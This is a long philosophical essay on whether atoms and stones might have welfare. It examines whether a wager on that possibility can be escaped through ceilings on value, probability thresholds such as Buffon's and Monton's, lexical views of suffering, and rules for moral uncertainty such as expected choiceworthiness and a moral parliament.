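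The ceiling involves the first kind of inconsistency. Under it, a 50% chance of three lives is worth almost 1.5, which makes it better than one life for certain. But if the numbers of lives are multiplied by a trillion, the certain option is better, at 0.632 trillion against 0.475 trillion for the gamble, even though the odds and proportions are the same. This inconsistency seems easier to accept than Wilkinson's other costs, since anyone who sets a ceiling already thinks that the value of extra welfare depends on how much there is.

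Wilkinson also argues that we would have to let remote events we can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt, change how our options rank. He is updating an objection Derek Parfit made to the view that we should maximise average welfare. Parfit thought it absurd that research on the ancient Egyptians could tell us whether to have children.

Some ceilings have this consequence even when we know exactly what happened in the past. One example is *V* = *B* × *x*/(*x* + *k*), which also approaches *B*. In an otherwise empty world, creating *k* good lives for certain is worth 0.5*B*, while a 50% chance of creating 9*k* lives is worth 0.45*B*, so the certain option is better. If the ancient world already contained *k* good lives, the certain option adds only 0.167*B* and the gamble adds 0.205*B* in expectation, so the gamble is better, and a discovery in Egyptology could reverse the ranking.

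The exponential formula avoids this problem as long as we know how much welfare there was. Past welfare multiplies the value of every later addition by the same factor, as it did for Ben when he was certain about atoms. But distant events matter if the welfare they involve depends on the same facts as whether our acts succeed. Beckstead and Thomas describe such a case with another galaxy, to which we can add numbers using our ceiling of a trillion. One project has a 1 in 10^15 chance of creating 28 trillion good lives. Another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating a trillion times as many. Suppose the first can succeed only if a distant galaxy is empty, and the second only if that galaxy already holds 28 trillion good lives. The first project is then worth 0.001 of a life and the second only 0.0007, although the second offers a trillion times as many lives at a trillion times the probability.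 Ben's tank has the same structure, because heating it can help only in a universe already full of welfare.

Welfare far away may sometimes properly affect what we do here. Tarsney imagines that a black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and that humanity can build only one of two ships to escape. One will work only if the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. The other will work only if humans are probably alone. The two possibilities are equally likely, and each person has the same chance of surviving either way. Tarsney finds it reasonable to build the second ship, because it prevents a universe with no intelligent life left. Ben's case is much harder to accept, however, because he acts on a one-in-a-million doubt rather than an even chance.

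Wilkinson's remaining objection is that people who deny fanaticism often fail to rank options in the way they already know they would if they learned more. Ranking options by expected value, with a ceiling on value, avoids this. If one option would have the higher expected value whatever we learned, it also has the higher expected value now, because its expected value now is an average over what we might learn.

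Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* disagrees with Wilkinson and favours a theory that would not have us give up a sure good for a gamble that will almost certainly fail. Both views lead to conclusions that hardly anyone believes at first, so the dispute depends partly on how far we trust our reactions to such extreme cases.

### Why suffering needs a separate argument

A limit on how bad suffering can be is harder to believe in than a limit on how good happiness can be. A ten-thousandth trip to the beach may add little to a life, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that each further year of a bad life seems no less bad than the one before.

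A floor also encourages appalling gambles. Suppose ten trillion people will certainly live in misery, which puts the world 99.995% of the way to the floor. You could instead take a gamble with a 1% chance that nobody suffers and a 99% chance that 10^80 people do. Because the world can't fall below the floor, the gamble puts it only 99% of the way down on average, so the gamble scores better under the formula than the certain misery.

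If we limit the world's net total value, enough happiness can also make suffering hardly count. In the bad version of Newberry's largest future, one year in a million is spent in torment, or 10^50 years in all. Unless a year of torment is about a million times as bad as a good year is good, the total remains far above zero and the world's value stays at its ceiling, so preventing all that torment would be worth practically nothing. We could avoid this by setting separate limits for happiness and suffering, but the gamble with 10^80 lives would still be the better choice under the limit on suffering.

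A ceiling on value without a matching floor limits only the half of the wager that concerns happiness. Suppose Dora thinks that if atoms matter in the generous way, they are as likely to be miserable as happy. The possible happiness is worth at most half of 1% of a trillion, or 5 × 10^9 lives. The possible misery still counts in full, as half of 1% of 10^60, or 5 × 10^57 lives. Tomasik worries mainly about suffering, so a ceiling on happiness alone hardly affects his version of the argument.

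### When the rest of the world is uncertain

Tarsney takes a position between fanaticism and its rejection. He thinks a rational person may maximise the expectation of any bounded function that increases with value, or may leave some extreme choices unranked. In his view, rationality rules out only the most thorough forms of each attitude. These are unlimited fanaticism, which he excludes because of its paradoxes, and the opposite rule that led to a million-step circle.

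He then uses stochastic dominance to argue that this freedom is narrower in practice than it looks. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. Nearly everyone, including people who believe in a ceiling, agrees that we should prefer a dominant option, because it has a higher expected value under any function that increases with value.

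If we count only what our acts bring about, a long shot never dominates a sure thing, because the sure thing is more likely to do at least a little good. That can change once we also count the welfare we can't affect. Tarsney estimates that our uncertainty about the welfare of past humans alone amounts to billions of lives, and including animals makes it larger.

Suppose the total welfare in the rest of the world could lie anywhere in a range of about a billion lives, and pick a level near the middle of that range. Saving one person raises the total to that level only if it would otherwise have fallen just short, which has a probability of about one in a billion. A gamble might instead offer a 1 in 100 million chance of a gain larger than the whole range. If it succeeds, it raises the total past that level whenever the rest of the world falls short, which happens about half the time. The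 gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching the level by about 1 in 200 million, about five times as much as saving one person does.

To dominate, the gamble must also give at least as good a chance of reaching every other level. This is hardest at very low levels, because the value in the rest of the world (the background) rarely falls below them, so the gamble can rarely make the difference in reaching them. Tarsney's result therefore needs a background with heavy tails, meaning that extremely good and extremely bad totals are not too improbable. Given such a background, a long shot with a large enough payoff dominates roughly when its probability exceeds the sure benefit divided by the spread of the background. If the sure benefit is one life and the spread is a billion lives, the threshold is about one in a billion.

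Below that probability, dominance no longer decides the choice, however large the payoff. Tarsney's earlier *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) states that enough background uncertainty brings us back to expected value, but that more is needed the more a choice depends on tiny chances of astronomical payoffs. He thinks that giving money to reduce the risk of human extinction probably dominates spending it on health programmes that save a life for about $3,500. He doesn't think dominance obliges you to wear full protective equipment to work daily in case you are carrying an unnoticed germ that could end humanity.

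Welfare in matter might look like an ideal background, since we can't affect most atoms and know almost nothing about how they fare. Suppose someone is certain that atoms matter 10^-20 as much as people, but has no idea whether their lives are good or bad. The total might be anywhere from −10^60 to 10^60 lives. If every total in that range is about equally likely, saving one person has a 1 in 2 × 10^60 chance of lifting the total past any given level. Charity Z, with its 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 people, raises the chance of reaching that level by ten times as much, just as it saves ten times as many lives in expectation. It would therefore beat Charity A even for someone who believes in a ceiling, except perhaps at the extreme ends of the range.

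But Charity Z stops dominating if the person has even a very small doubt that atoms have welfare. If their credence that atoms have no welfare is one in a million, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the total lies in the ordinary range of about a billion lives. Saving one person then raises the chance of reaching a level in the middle of that range by about 10^-6 × 10^-9, or 10^-15. Charity Z has only a 10^-26 chance of success, so it can't raise the chance of reaching any level by more than that. Someone who believes in a ceiling can therefore choose Charity A again. For Charity Z to win at these levels, the doubt would have to be below roughly 10^-50.

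Nobody is entitled to that much confidence about the welfare of atoms. For Dora, who is 99% sure that atoms don't matter in any practical sense, the uncertainty that counts comes almost entirely from people and animals. Her uncertainty about matter gives the distribution of background welfare longer tails, which may help, but it doesn't widen the middle of the distribution. The reasoning also assumed that the gamble's success is independent of how much welfare there is elsewhere. An attempt to help atoms violates that assumption, because it can succeed only if matter has welfare.

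### Faint harms and extreme suffering

Another way to limit the wager is to deny that small harms can ever add up to a great one. On a lexical view, some harms take absolute priority over others. For example, we would compare two worlds by how much extreme suffering they contain, and consider lesser harms only to break ties. The view Vinding mentions about tiny discomforts and extreme suffering is lexical.

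This answers Ben without any ceiling on value. If a proton's repulsion is at most a faint discomfort, 10^80 such discomforts matter less than one person's agony. If we are certain we can help that person, doing so then comes before anything we could do for protons.

The answer may not cover weakly implemented minds. On Bostrom's account, a fractional pain is smaller in quantity but no milder. A system that runs a mind in agony to a tiny degree therefore contains a tiny quantity of extreme suffering, which belongs in the category that takes priority. If a lexical view adds up quantities within that category, enough of these tiny quantities would outweigh a human being's agony, and even one would outweigh all the headaches on Earth combined.

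Lexical views also have trouble with probability. If we combine one with expected value, any reduction in the chance of extreme suffering, however small, takes priority over the certain relief of lesser harms. Suppose you could either cure everyone's headaches or lower by 10^-30 the chance that one person is tortured. On the lexical view, you should choose the second, even if the reduction were only 10^-300. So although the view prevents large numbers of faint harms from outweighing extreme suffering, it is at least as sensitive to tiny probabilities as the fanaticism we wanted to avoid.

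A lexical view also has difficulty saying where extreme suffering begins. A series of pains could run from torture to a mild itch, each very slightly milder than the last. It seems that for each pain, a large enough number of the next one would be worse. If so, and if "worse than" is transitive, enough itches are worse than torture. To avoid this conclusion, a lexical view has to say that somewhere in the series, one pain is worse than any number of pains that are barely milder. The devil's trades have the same structure, with probability in place of intensity.

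We could avoid the obsession with tiny probabilities by putting a ceiling on faint harms instead of ranking them second. Suppose all faint harms together can never count for more than half as much as one case of torture. Then no number of them could be as bad as one case, but relieving a great many for certain can still be better than reducing the chance of one case by 10%. But headaches would presumably count as faint harms too. If protons suffer even slightly, there are so many that they may already have brought the total close to the ceiling, and curing every headache on Earth would then be worth almost nothing.

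## Can the hypothesis be ignored as too improbable?

Instead of limiting how much outcomes can be worth, we could treat every probability below some threshold as zero. If the probability that ordinary matter has welfare were below the threshold, we could ignore the wager no matter how many atoms there are.

### Proposed thresholds

Philosophers call this policy Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay defending the policy, Bernoulli proposed it in 1714 to solve the St. Petersburg paradox. In one version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The game saves 2 lives if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, and twice as many again for each further flip. A game of *n* flips has a probability of 1/2^*n* and saves 2^*n* lives, so each possible length adds 1 life to the expected value. Because there is no limit on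 the length, the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore prefer one play of the game to saving a billion people for certain.

Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold makes the expected-value sum finite. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton are the best-known recent defenders of this policy. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes the simplest version, in which we assume that very improbable outcomes won't happen and then maximise expected value over the rest.

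Barrett reports three proposals for the threshold. In 1777 Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, and in 1785 Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Both started from small everyday probabilities that people routinely neglect. Monton suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10^-16. With Buffon's threshold we would ignore the chance of the game lasting more than 13 flips, so playing would be worth about 13 lives, compared with about 50 with Monton's.

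Ordinary precautions limit how high the threshold can be. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a seatbelt on such a trip is sensible. But someone who used Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold would treat the risk as zero. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that we should make one decision about all our driving. The lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, which is above all three thresholds.

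### What credence the hypothesis deserves

Weakly implemented minds matter in the way the wager requires only if four claims are true. The probabilities below are only illustrations, and each is conditional on the earlier claims being true.

1. Computationalism is true of experience: 0.4.
2. The right account of implementation is permissive enough for ordinary matter to run mind-like computations, at least weakly: 0.05.
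3. Some of these weak minds have states that feel good or bad: 0.3.
4. Their weight doesn't vanish, so that enough of them could matter more than people do: 0.5.

The product is 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. That is 30 times Buffon's threshold and 6 trillion times Monton's.

Most people who reject the hypothesis would want to lower the second number, because few philosophers of computation accept such a permissive account. The fourth may also be too high. If a mind's weight halves with each bit needed to specify the interpretation, a human mind in a stone has almost no weight. Lowering the fourth number to one in a million reduces the product to 6 × 10^-9, which is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but still 12 million times Monton's. Four equal probabilities would each have to be about 1 in 6,700 to bring the product down to Monton's threshold, which would require great confidence on four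 disputed questions.

Someone who agrees with Tomasik that suffering, like consciousness, is a matter of degree would put the third number close to 1, which would raise the product to about 0.01.

Matter might also have welfare for reasons unrelated to computationalism. Tomasik points out that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a unified whole, attributes some consciousness even to hydrogen ions. He agrees with Scott Aaronson that the theory seems flawed, since some trivial calculations could score higher on it than a human brain. But even a 1% credence in the theory, multiplied by the same 0.3 and 0.5, would add 0.0015 to the total.

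Some people will feel that they don't need these numbers because they know that stones feel nothing. An alternative policy, knowledge-based discounting, would suit them. Under this policy, we take everything we know as given and then maximise expected value, so we ignore a possibility because we know it is false, not because its probability is small. But it is hard to show that anyone knows that stones feel nothing. Vinding, who doubts that suffering is widespread in nature, grants that we can't definitively rule it out in bacteria or even in fundamental physics. This concession gives the wager only a little support, because a possibility we can't rule out may still have a probability far below any threshold.

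### Dividing the hypothesis into versions

To compare a hypothesis with a threshold, we first have to decide what counts as one hypothesis. Suppose Eva has a credence of 0.001 that matter has welfare, which is ten times Buffon's threshold. The welfare could belong to atoms, molecules or whole stones, and it could depend on heat, energy or the number of bits processed. If Eva splits her hypothesis into 20 equally likely versions, each has a probability of 0.00005, or half of Buffon's threshold. She would then ignore all 20, although she still thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them is true.

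The table shows how many equal versions she would need to bring each one below the threshold.

| Threshold | Proposed by | Versions needed to hide a credence of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | 11 |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet | 145 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton | Just over 2 trillion |

Even 2 trillion versions are easy to produce, since 41 yes-or-no questions about the details can distinguish 2.2 trillion possibilities. Eva could also divide the opposite hypothesis, "matter has no welfare", into 20,000 equally likely versions. Each of those would fall below Buffon's threshold too, so she would have to ignore every possibility.

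Barrington (2022) calls this dependence on how we divide the possibilities "partition sensitivity". A driver who assesses each trip separately makes the same mistake as Eva, because a lifetime's risk can be divided into pieces small enough to ignore. Yoaav Isaacs holds that no probability can be rationally neglected. Defenders of thresholds instead look for a rule for grouping possibilities before comparing their combined probability with the threshold.

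One such rule, from *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, merges outcomes only if their payoffs are similar, for instance within a factor of ten. Without that restriction, merging a negligible chance of an enormous payoff with a negligible chance of a trivial one could bring both over the threshold. But whether Eva ignores the hypothesis can then depend on the factor chosen, and nothing about atoms or minds favours a factor of ten over a factor of 100,000. Suppose her credence of 0.001 is spread evenly over weights from 10^-60 to 10^-20. Merging weights within a factor of ten leaves 40 groups, each with a probability of 1 in 40,000, and by Buffon's threshold she ignores them all. Merging weights within a factor of 100,000 leaves eight groups, each with a probability of 1 in 8,000, and she has to count them all.

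The essay's author admits having no answer to an extreme case of this kind, in which two million outcomes are equally likely and each payoff is 100 times the one before. With a threshold of one in a million, the rule discards every outcome. The author regards the case as pathological, but in the wager, payoffs that span many orders of magnitude are normal, because the proposed ways of weighing a stone's mind disagree by far more than that.

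Tail discounting is a better repair. For each value, we consider the probability of an outcome at least that good, rather than the probability of that exact outcome, and ignore only the values so high that this probability is below the threshold. We do the same for very bad values, using the probability of an outcome at least that bad. Suppose Eva could benefit matter if it has welfare, and each of her 20 versions of the hypothesis gives a different benefit. The chance of the largest benefit is 1 in 20,000, so she ignores it. But the chance of getting at least the second largest is 1 in 10,000, which is not below Buffon's threshold, so she counts that one and the 18 smaller ones. Nearly all of her original credence still counts, so dividing the hypothesis makes little difference and she can no longer escape the wager.

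### The chance of making a difference

Kosonen and Cibinel both object that tail discounting makes our choices depend on what might happen anyway. In Barrett's example, one charity will certainly save 1,000 lives, while a research project has a 10^-18 chance of creating 10^27 lives. A tail discounter gives to the charity. Suppose there is also an independent 1% chance that 10^27 lives will exist whatever we do. The probability of a future that good is then slightly over 1%, so the tail discounter no longer ignores it and chooses the research project, even though the project is still almost certain to achieve nothing. A small credence in vast happiness throughout matter could have the same effect as that 1%, and lead tail discounters to favour long shots that have nothing to do with atoms.

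Barrett is more attracted to difference-making discounting, on which we ignore tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. On this view, the probability that Eva's act will help must pass the threshold, not just her credence that matter has welfare.

If we have a credence of 0.003 that matter has welfare, and a one-in-a-million chance that heat would then improve the welfare of the tank of water, heating the tank has a 3 × 10^-9 chance of making a difference. We can ignore that chance under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, but not under Monton's. A project with a 10^-29 chance of improving the lives of all atoms falls below every proposed threshold. So a threshold can rule out many of the acts that the wager might recommend, even if it can't rule out the hypothesis.

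A probability threshold doesn't let us ignore acts whose effects are more predictable. Suppose a civilisation could turn hot stars into cold computers. If matter has welfare, suppose there is a 60% chance that this would increase it and a 40% chance that it would reduce it. With a probability of 0.003 that matter has welfare, the overall chances are 0.0018 and 0.0012. Both are above every threshold considered here, so applying the threshold doesn't change the expected value, which is enormous because there are so many atoms.

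Whether a chance is too small to matter may also depend on how many acts we consider together. A donor's ten dollars may have a negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests assessing them as part of everything humanity spends on the problem. If we did the same for research on matter, the combined chance of success might rise above the threshold, and we could not then dismiss the research just because each small grant is unlikely to succeed.

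### Sharp thresholds and circular trades

It is hard to believe that a probability of 1 in 144,768 matters and a slightly smaller one doesn't. Monton responds by discounting probabilities gradually, so that those just above the threshold count for almost nothing. Gradual discounting makes little difference to the wager. If Dora gave the generous measure of an atom's weight only a thousandth of its usual influence, the atoms would still count for as much as 10^55 people.

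Barrett prefers a vague threshold. He thinks some probabilities are clearly negligible, even though no small reduction ever seems to make a probability negligible. Similarly, some collections of sand grains are clearly heaps and others clearly aren't, even though removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. A vague threshold also blocks the argument from the devil's trades, which assumes that a big enough prize can always make up for a slight loss of probability. Barrett accepts this assumption only when both probabilities are clearly worth considering. His view seems reasonable for his example of a research project involving a mythical substance, which has a 10^-18 chance of success. It gives much less reason to ignore a credence of 0.003, which is higher than the probability of many risks we take seriously.

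Thresholds can also lead people to spend money and gain nothing. Kosonen's argument for this involves learning new information, and Barrett illustrates it with two boxes and a threshold of 5%, chosen to keep the numbers simple. There is a 10% chance that the boxes are winners. If they are, the safe box contains $1,000 and the risky box has an even chance of containing $1,000,000 or nothing. If they are losers, the safe box contains $10 and the risky box $20. The risky box has a 5% chance of holding the million, so you ignore that possibility and value the box at $20. The safe box is worth $109, so you pay a little to have it. Then you learn whether the boxes are winners. If they are losers, you prefer the risky box because $20 is better than $10. If they are winners, you prefer it because the chance of a million is now 50%, which you can't ignore. Either way you pay to swap and end up with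 the risky box, which you could have had for free.

Cibinel's objection applies only to difference-making discounting. In this example, you again ignore any change in probability of 5% or less. You start with a certain $1,000,000 and pay a small fee to exchange it for a 95% chance of the million plus a sure $50, because you ignore the lost 5%. For the same reason, you then pay to move to a 90% chance plus a sure $100. Someone then offers you the certain million back. This improves your chance by 10%, too much to ignore, so you pay a third fee and end up where you began, minus the three fees.

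Barrett's defence is that fanatics are no better off. Suppose a fanatic holds one of two separate St. Petersburg games that pay dollars, and the other game always pays a dollar more for the same number of flips. The fanatic will pay something to exchange their game for the richer one. If the richer game then pays $9, they will give up the $9 and pay any finite price to get the poorer game back, because they value an unplayed St. Petersburg game above any finite sum. The fanatic can therefore lose an unlimited amount, which seems worse than paying a few fees.

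This is a good reply to anyone who rejects thresholds for the sake of perfect consistency. It is less decisive as a comparison, since the fanatic's losses depend on a game with infinitely many outcomes, while Kosonen's case needs only two boxes. *Tiny probabilities of great value* leaves open whether we can learn anything about finite cases from such infinite ones. Barrett claims only that the arguments for fanaticism don't outweigh its implausibility, and he doesn't settle on a threshold or a way of applying it.

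### Sebo's rule and the status of stones

In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo proposes giving moral consideration to any being with a "reasonable, non-negligible chance" of mattering. He compares this with drunk driving, which is wrong even though a given trip may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone. He doesn't think we can say exactly where negligible risks begin.

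In *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026), Sebo notes that one could give some consideration to everything with a nonzero chance of being conscious. He doesn't have stones particularly in mind, but this rule would include them. A stricter version requires a non-negligible chance. Sebo credits Monton with a range of thresholds, from 1 in 10 quadrillion to 1 in 10,000, and observes that all of them would include a being with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being conscious.

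At our illustrative probability of 0.003, a stone qualifies. If we lower the probability of a permissive account of implementation from 0.05 to 0.001, the stone's probability falls to 0.00006, and it qualifies by Condorcet's threshold but not by Buffon's. The rule might also include a stone's atoms but not the stone. As *Everything and nothing is conscious* points out, an object can consist of spinning particles without spinning itself, so perhaps it can consist of feeling particles without feeling anything.

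Qualifying for moral consideration doesn't give a being much weight. If ants have a 10% chance of being conscious and can suffer a tenth as much as people, Sebo would count their worst pain as about 1% as bad as the worst human pain. By the same method, a stone with a 0.003 chance of having a mind of weight 10^-20 would count for 3 × 10^-23 of a person, which is too little to affect how we treat a single stone. But the wager begins with the same multiplication of *p* by *w*, and the rule doesn't stop us from adding up the results.

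Sebo gives a different reason to set stones aside. He distinguishes what is ideal in theory from what people can manage in practice. People are better at following simple rules and making gradual changes, so he thinks a narrower moral circle may sometimes work better for now. That is a sensible policy for governments and most individuals, but it gives Eva no reason to change her credence or to ignore matter when deciding what would be best in principle.

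### Countless rival wagers

Tomasik complains that we can invent as many Pascal-style wagers as we like. A well-known example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises you an astronomical reward if you hand over your wallet. However little you trust the stranger, they can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Hiller and Hasan reply that there are many possible muggers, and you merely happen to be thinking about this one's offer. You might also receive a huge reward for keeping your wallet, and you can discount the stranger's offer if enough of these other possible rewards balance it.

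We can invent rivals to the wager about matter in the same way. Perhaps empty space has welfare, and every effort to help atoms makes empty space worse off. If this were as likely as welfare in atoms, and as much were at stake, the two would cancel out. But this reply works only if the rivals balance exactly, and Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if they always did. Even a tiny imbalance is enough to determine what someone who maximises expected value should do.

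The hypothesis about atoms also has better support than the one about empty space, because Tomasik derives it from his general view of consciousness. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that empty space resents our concern for atoms.

This makes the wager less arbitrary, but it is still unstable. Suppose Eva starts with our illustrative credence of 0.003, then reads an argument against permissive accounts of implementation that lowers it a hundredfold, to 0.00003. If she uses Buffon's threshold, matter drops from her highest priority to counting for nothing. If she uses no threshold, atoms may still outrank people, but any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however remote, will outrank both. This kind of instability is why Tomasik thinks we should never take such wagers at face value.

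## How should uncertainty between moral theories be handled?

The credence of 0.003 was calculated by multiplying four probabilities, which makes sense if every step is a question of fact. But some steps, such as whether a stone's faint processes amount to pain or how much a weak mind counts, may be questions about what we should value. It is less clear how to multiply by a probability for those steps.

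### Facts about stones and attitudes to them

On a realist view of consciousness, a stone either has faint experiences or it doesn't, even if nobody can ever find out which. Two people might agree about every atom in the stone and still disagree about its experiences, and one of them would be wrong. We can call this the factual reading of the hypothesis.

Tomasik denies that there is a further fact about whether a physical process suffers. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, he describes panpsychism as "a moral attitude that we adopt toward physical processes", not a claim that is true or false. On this evaluative reading, once we know exactly how two protons repel each other, we can only decide whether the process is enough like suffering for us to care about it. Two biologists can similarly disagree about whether a virus is alive while agreeing about everything it does.

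On either reading, much of the uncertainty in the wager is about facts, such as how many atoms there are, whether particles keep appearing in empty space, and whether a stone's parts depend on one another in the way Chalmers requires. Tomasik does not object to taking expected values over uncertainties like these.

The factual reading makes the wager harder to escape. Tomasik points out that someone who thinks consciousness is an objective property, which a system either has or lacks, should still give some probability to a pair of short-lived particles having it. That person may find panpsychism much less plausible than Tomasik does, but the probability they assign is an ordinary one, so they can multiply it by the number of particles. On the evaluative reading, it isn't obvious that this multiplication makes sense.

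### The two-envelopes problem

The difficulty is named after an old puzzle in which one of two envelopes holds twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold half as much as yours or twice as much. If so, it holds 1.25 times as much on average, and you should switch. But once you have switched, the same reasoning favours switching back.

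Suppose Fiona is unsure between two views about atoms. She has 1% credence in the generous view, on which an atom has a weight of 10^-60, and 99% credence in the strict view, on which its weight is 10^-90. She can either give each of the 10^10 people alive one unit of welfare, or give each of 10^80 atoms one unit times its weight. The table shows what each group's benefit is worth, using first a person and then an atom as the unit.

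| View | Credence | Atoms, in human units | People, in human units | Atoms, in atom units | People, in atom units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1% | 10^20 | 10^10 | 10^80 | 10^70 |
| Strict | 99% | 10^-10 | 10^10 | 10^80 | 10^100 |
| Expected value | | 10^18 | 10^10 | 10^80 | 9.9 × 10^99 |

In human units, the expected weight of an atom is 0.01 × 10^-60 + 0.99 × 10^-90, or almost exactly 10^-62, so the atoms outweigh the people by a factor of 100 million. In atom units, a person counts for 10^60 atoms on the generous view and 10^90 on the strict one. The credence-weighted average is 9.9 × 10^89, so the people outweigh the atoms by a factor of about 10^20. Fiona's credences and each view's ranking of the two options are the same in both calculations.

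Changing the units changes only the relative size of the two views' numbers. Let *r* be a person's value on the strict view divided by a person's value on the generous view. In human units, a person is worth 1 on both views, so *r* is 1. In atom units, *r* is 10^30. Atoms outweigh people in expected value when *r* is below about 10^8, and people outweigh atoms when it is higher.

In an essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that no value of *r* is the right one. A utilitarian who multiplies all their values by 1,000 will make the same choices, so neither view determines how its numbers compare with the other's. He credits the forum user DanielLC with noticing in 2009 that one can turn the argument for caring about small brains into an argument for caring about large ones, and Shulman with suggesting the comparison to the two envelopes problem.

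The problem affects Fiona, and Dora on the evaluative reading, but not Ben. Tomasik notes that the basic argument from the number of atoms assumes a single exchange rate between atoms and people. Ben has one, because he is practically certain that an atom counts 10^-20 times as much as a person.

Changing the unit can even change whether a life counts as good or bad. Tomasik imagines Jim, who has a fairly painless childhood, develops cancer at 23 and suffers for months before he dies. A traditional utilitarian might score Jim's happiness at +10 and his suffering at −1. Someone who takes extreme suffering more seriously might think it outweighed his happiness ten to one, which we could write as +10 and −100 or as +0.1 and −1. If we give the two views equal credence, the average value of Jim's life is −40.5 using the first pair and +4.05 using the second. Anyone unsure how to weigh suffering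 against happiness in atoms faces the same reversal.

### When to measure everything in human units

A fixed unit is justified when we have one standard of value and are unsure only about the facts. In Tomasik's example, you value only the rate at which neurons fire in certain pleasure-related parts of the brain, and you can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. You have measured that one human scores 1. You haven't measured elephants as carefully, and think two of them together are equally likely to score 0.5 or 2. Their expected score is 1.25, so you should create the elephants. Switching to the human would lose 0.25 on average, and no argument of this kind favors the human, because the score means the same thing in both cases.

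On the factual reading, atoms are like the elephants. We should measure value in human units because we know our own experience directly. A migraine hurts just as much whichever theory of consciousness is true, and however much atoms feel. We can therefore hold the value of a person fixed and treat only the value of the atoms as uncertain. That makes *r* equal to 1, so Fiona should help the atoms if she maximizes expected value.

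Human units give odd results when the other party can do the same calculation in its own units. Suppose you think an alien's pain is equally likely to be half or twice as intense as yours, and the alien thinks the same about your pain. Each of you then expects the other's pain to be 1.25 times as intense as your own, so each would rescue the other first. You could defend this by saying that you have different evidence, since each of you knows a different pain firsthand. You could also conclude that the credences were careless. If your own pain is already very intense, you should perhaps think it less likely that the alien's is twice as bad. Fiona should check her 1% for the same mistake, even though atoms can't do the calculation from their side.

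The evaluative reading also gives some support to human units. The generous and strict views may both give moral weight to human pain because of how it feels, and differ only about what else matters. It is then natural to give a person the same value on both. This argument fails if the views value people for different reasons. For example, one might give weight to any process that resembles avoidance, and the other only to beings that know they are in pain.

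### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The most influential rule for moral uncertainty treats theories like possible states of the world. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. We multiply this by our credence in the theory, add up the results across theories, and choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss this rule at length in *Moral Uncertainty*, including the worry that theories with very high stakes dominate the totals.

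They certainly do in Fiona's case, much as the generous measure did in Dora's. In human units, the rule favours the atoms unless Fiona's credence in the generous view is below one in ten billion.

Under this rule, Fiona's priorities can change again each time she thinks of a more extreme view. Tomasik mentions the possibility that moral weight grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Suppose that each extra neuron multiplies a person's weight by e, or about 2.718, and that one person has 0.00001% more neurons than everybody else. Those extra neurons, about 8,600 out of 86 billion, would make this person count for about 10^3,735 ordinary people. Even with a credence of 10^-100 in this view, Fiona would have to set the atoms aside and devote herself to this person.

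Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers two defences of the rule. The first borrows whatever solution works best for ordinary decisions under risk, such as a ceiling on value, but Baker thinks this is open to serious doubt. The second rescales the theories statistically before adding them up, and Baker argues that it fails.

### Giving every theory the same scale

The simplest way to rescale is by range. For each theory, we give the best option a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, and place the others proportionally in between. A theory then doesn't get more influence just because its original values were larger numbers.

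Suppose Fiona can help people, help atoms or do nothing. On the generous view, helping atoms gets 1 and helping people gets 10^-10. On the strict view, helping people gets 1 and helping atoms gets 10^-20. Weighted by her credences, helping people scores about 0.99 and helping atoms scores about 0.01, so she should help people. The result is the same whether she started with human units or atom units, because the rescaling removes *r*.

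We can also rescale each theory's values so that all the theories have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. Every option then affects the scale, not just the best and the worst. With these three options, people again beat atoms by 99 to 1.

The problem with both rules is that the result depends on what other options are on the list. Suppose a fourth option would let 10^13 more people live good lives, each worth one unit. Adding it stretches the strict view's range, so helping the present population now scores only 0.001 on that view. The generous view's range stays the same, because 10^13 lives are few compared with its 10^20. Helping atoms still scores 0.01 overall, which is now ten times the score for helping the people alive today. If the fourth option falls through, the ranking flips back, even though nothing about the atoms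 or the people has changed.

Fiona can't avoid this by taking the range over everything that could conceivably happen because, as MacAskill has pointed out, a theory that sets no limit on value has no best or worst outcome. Tomasik adds that the range rule would probably recommend selfishness to anyone who gives decent credence to the view that only their own welfare matters, because it is much easier to raise their own welfare by a tenth of its range than to do the same for all the animals on Earth.

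### A moral parliament

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different model, an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. We do what the delegates would agree on. Fiona's parliament has 99 delegates for the strict view and one for the generous view. If the delegates divide a $1 million budget equally among themselves, $990,000 goes to people and $10,000 to atoms.

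The delegates can also trade votes. Suppose that helping all the atoms would give one person a headache. On the strict view, the headache outweighs the atoms' whole benefit, which is worth 10^-10 of a person's. If these are the only two options, sparing the headache scores 0.99 under the range rule and helping the atoms scores 0.01. In a parliament, the 99 delegates could accept the headache in exchange for their colleague's vote on something they care about more.

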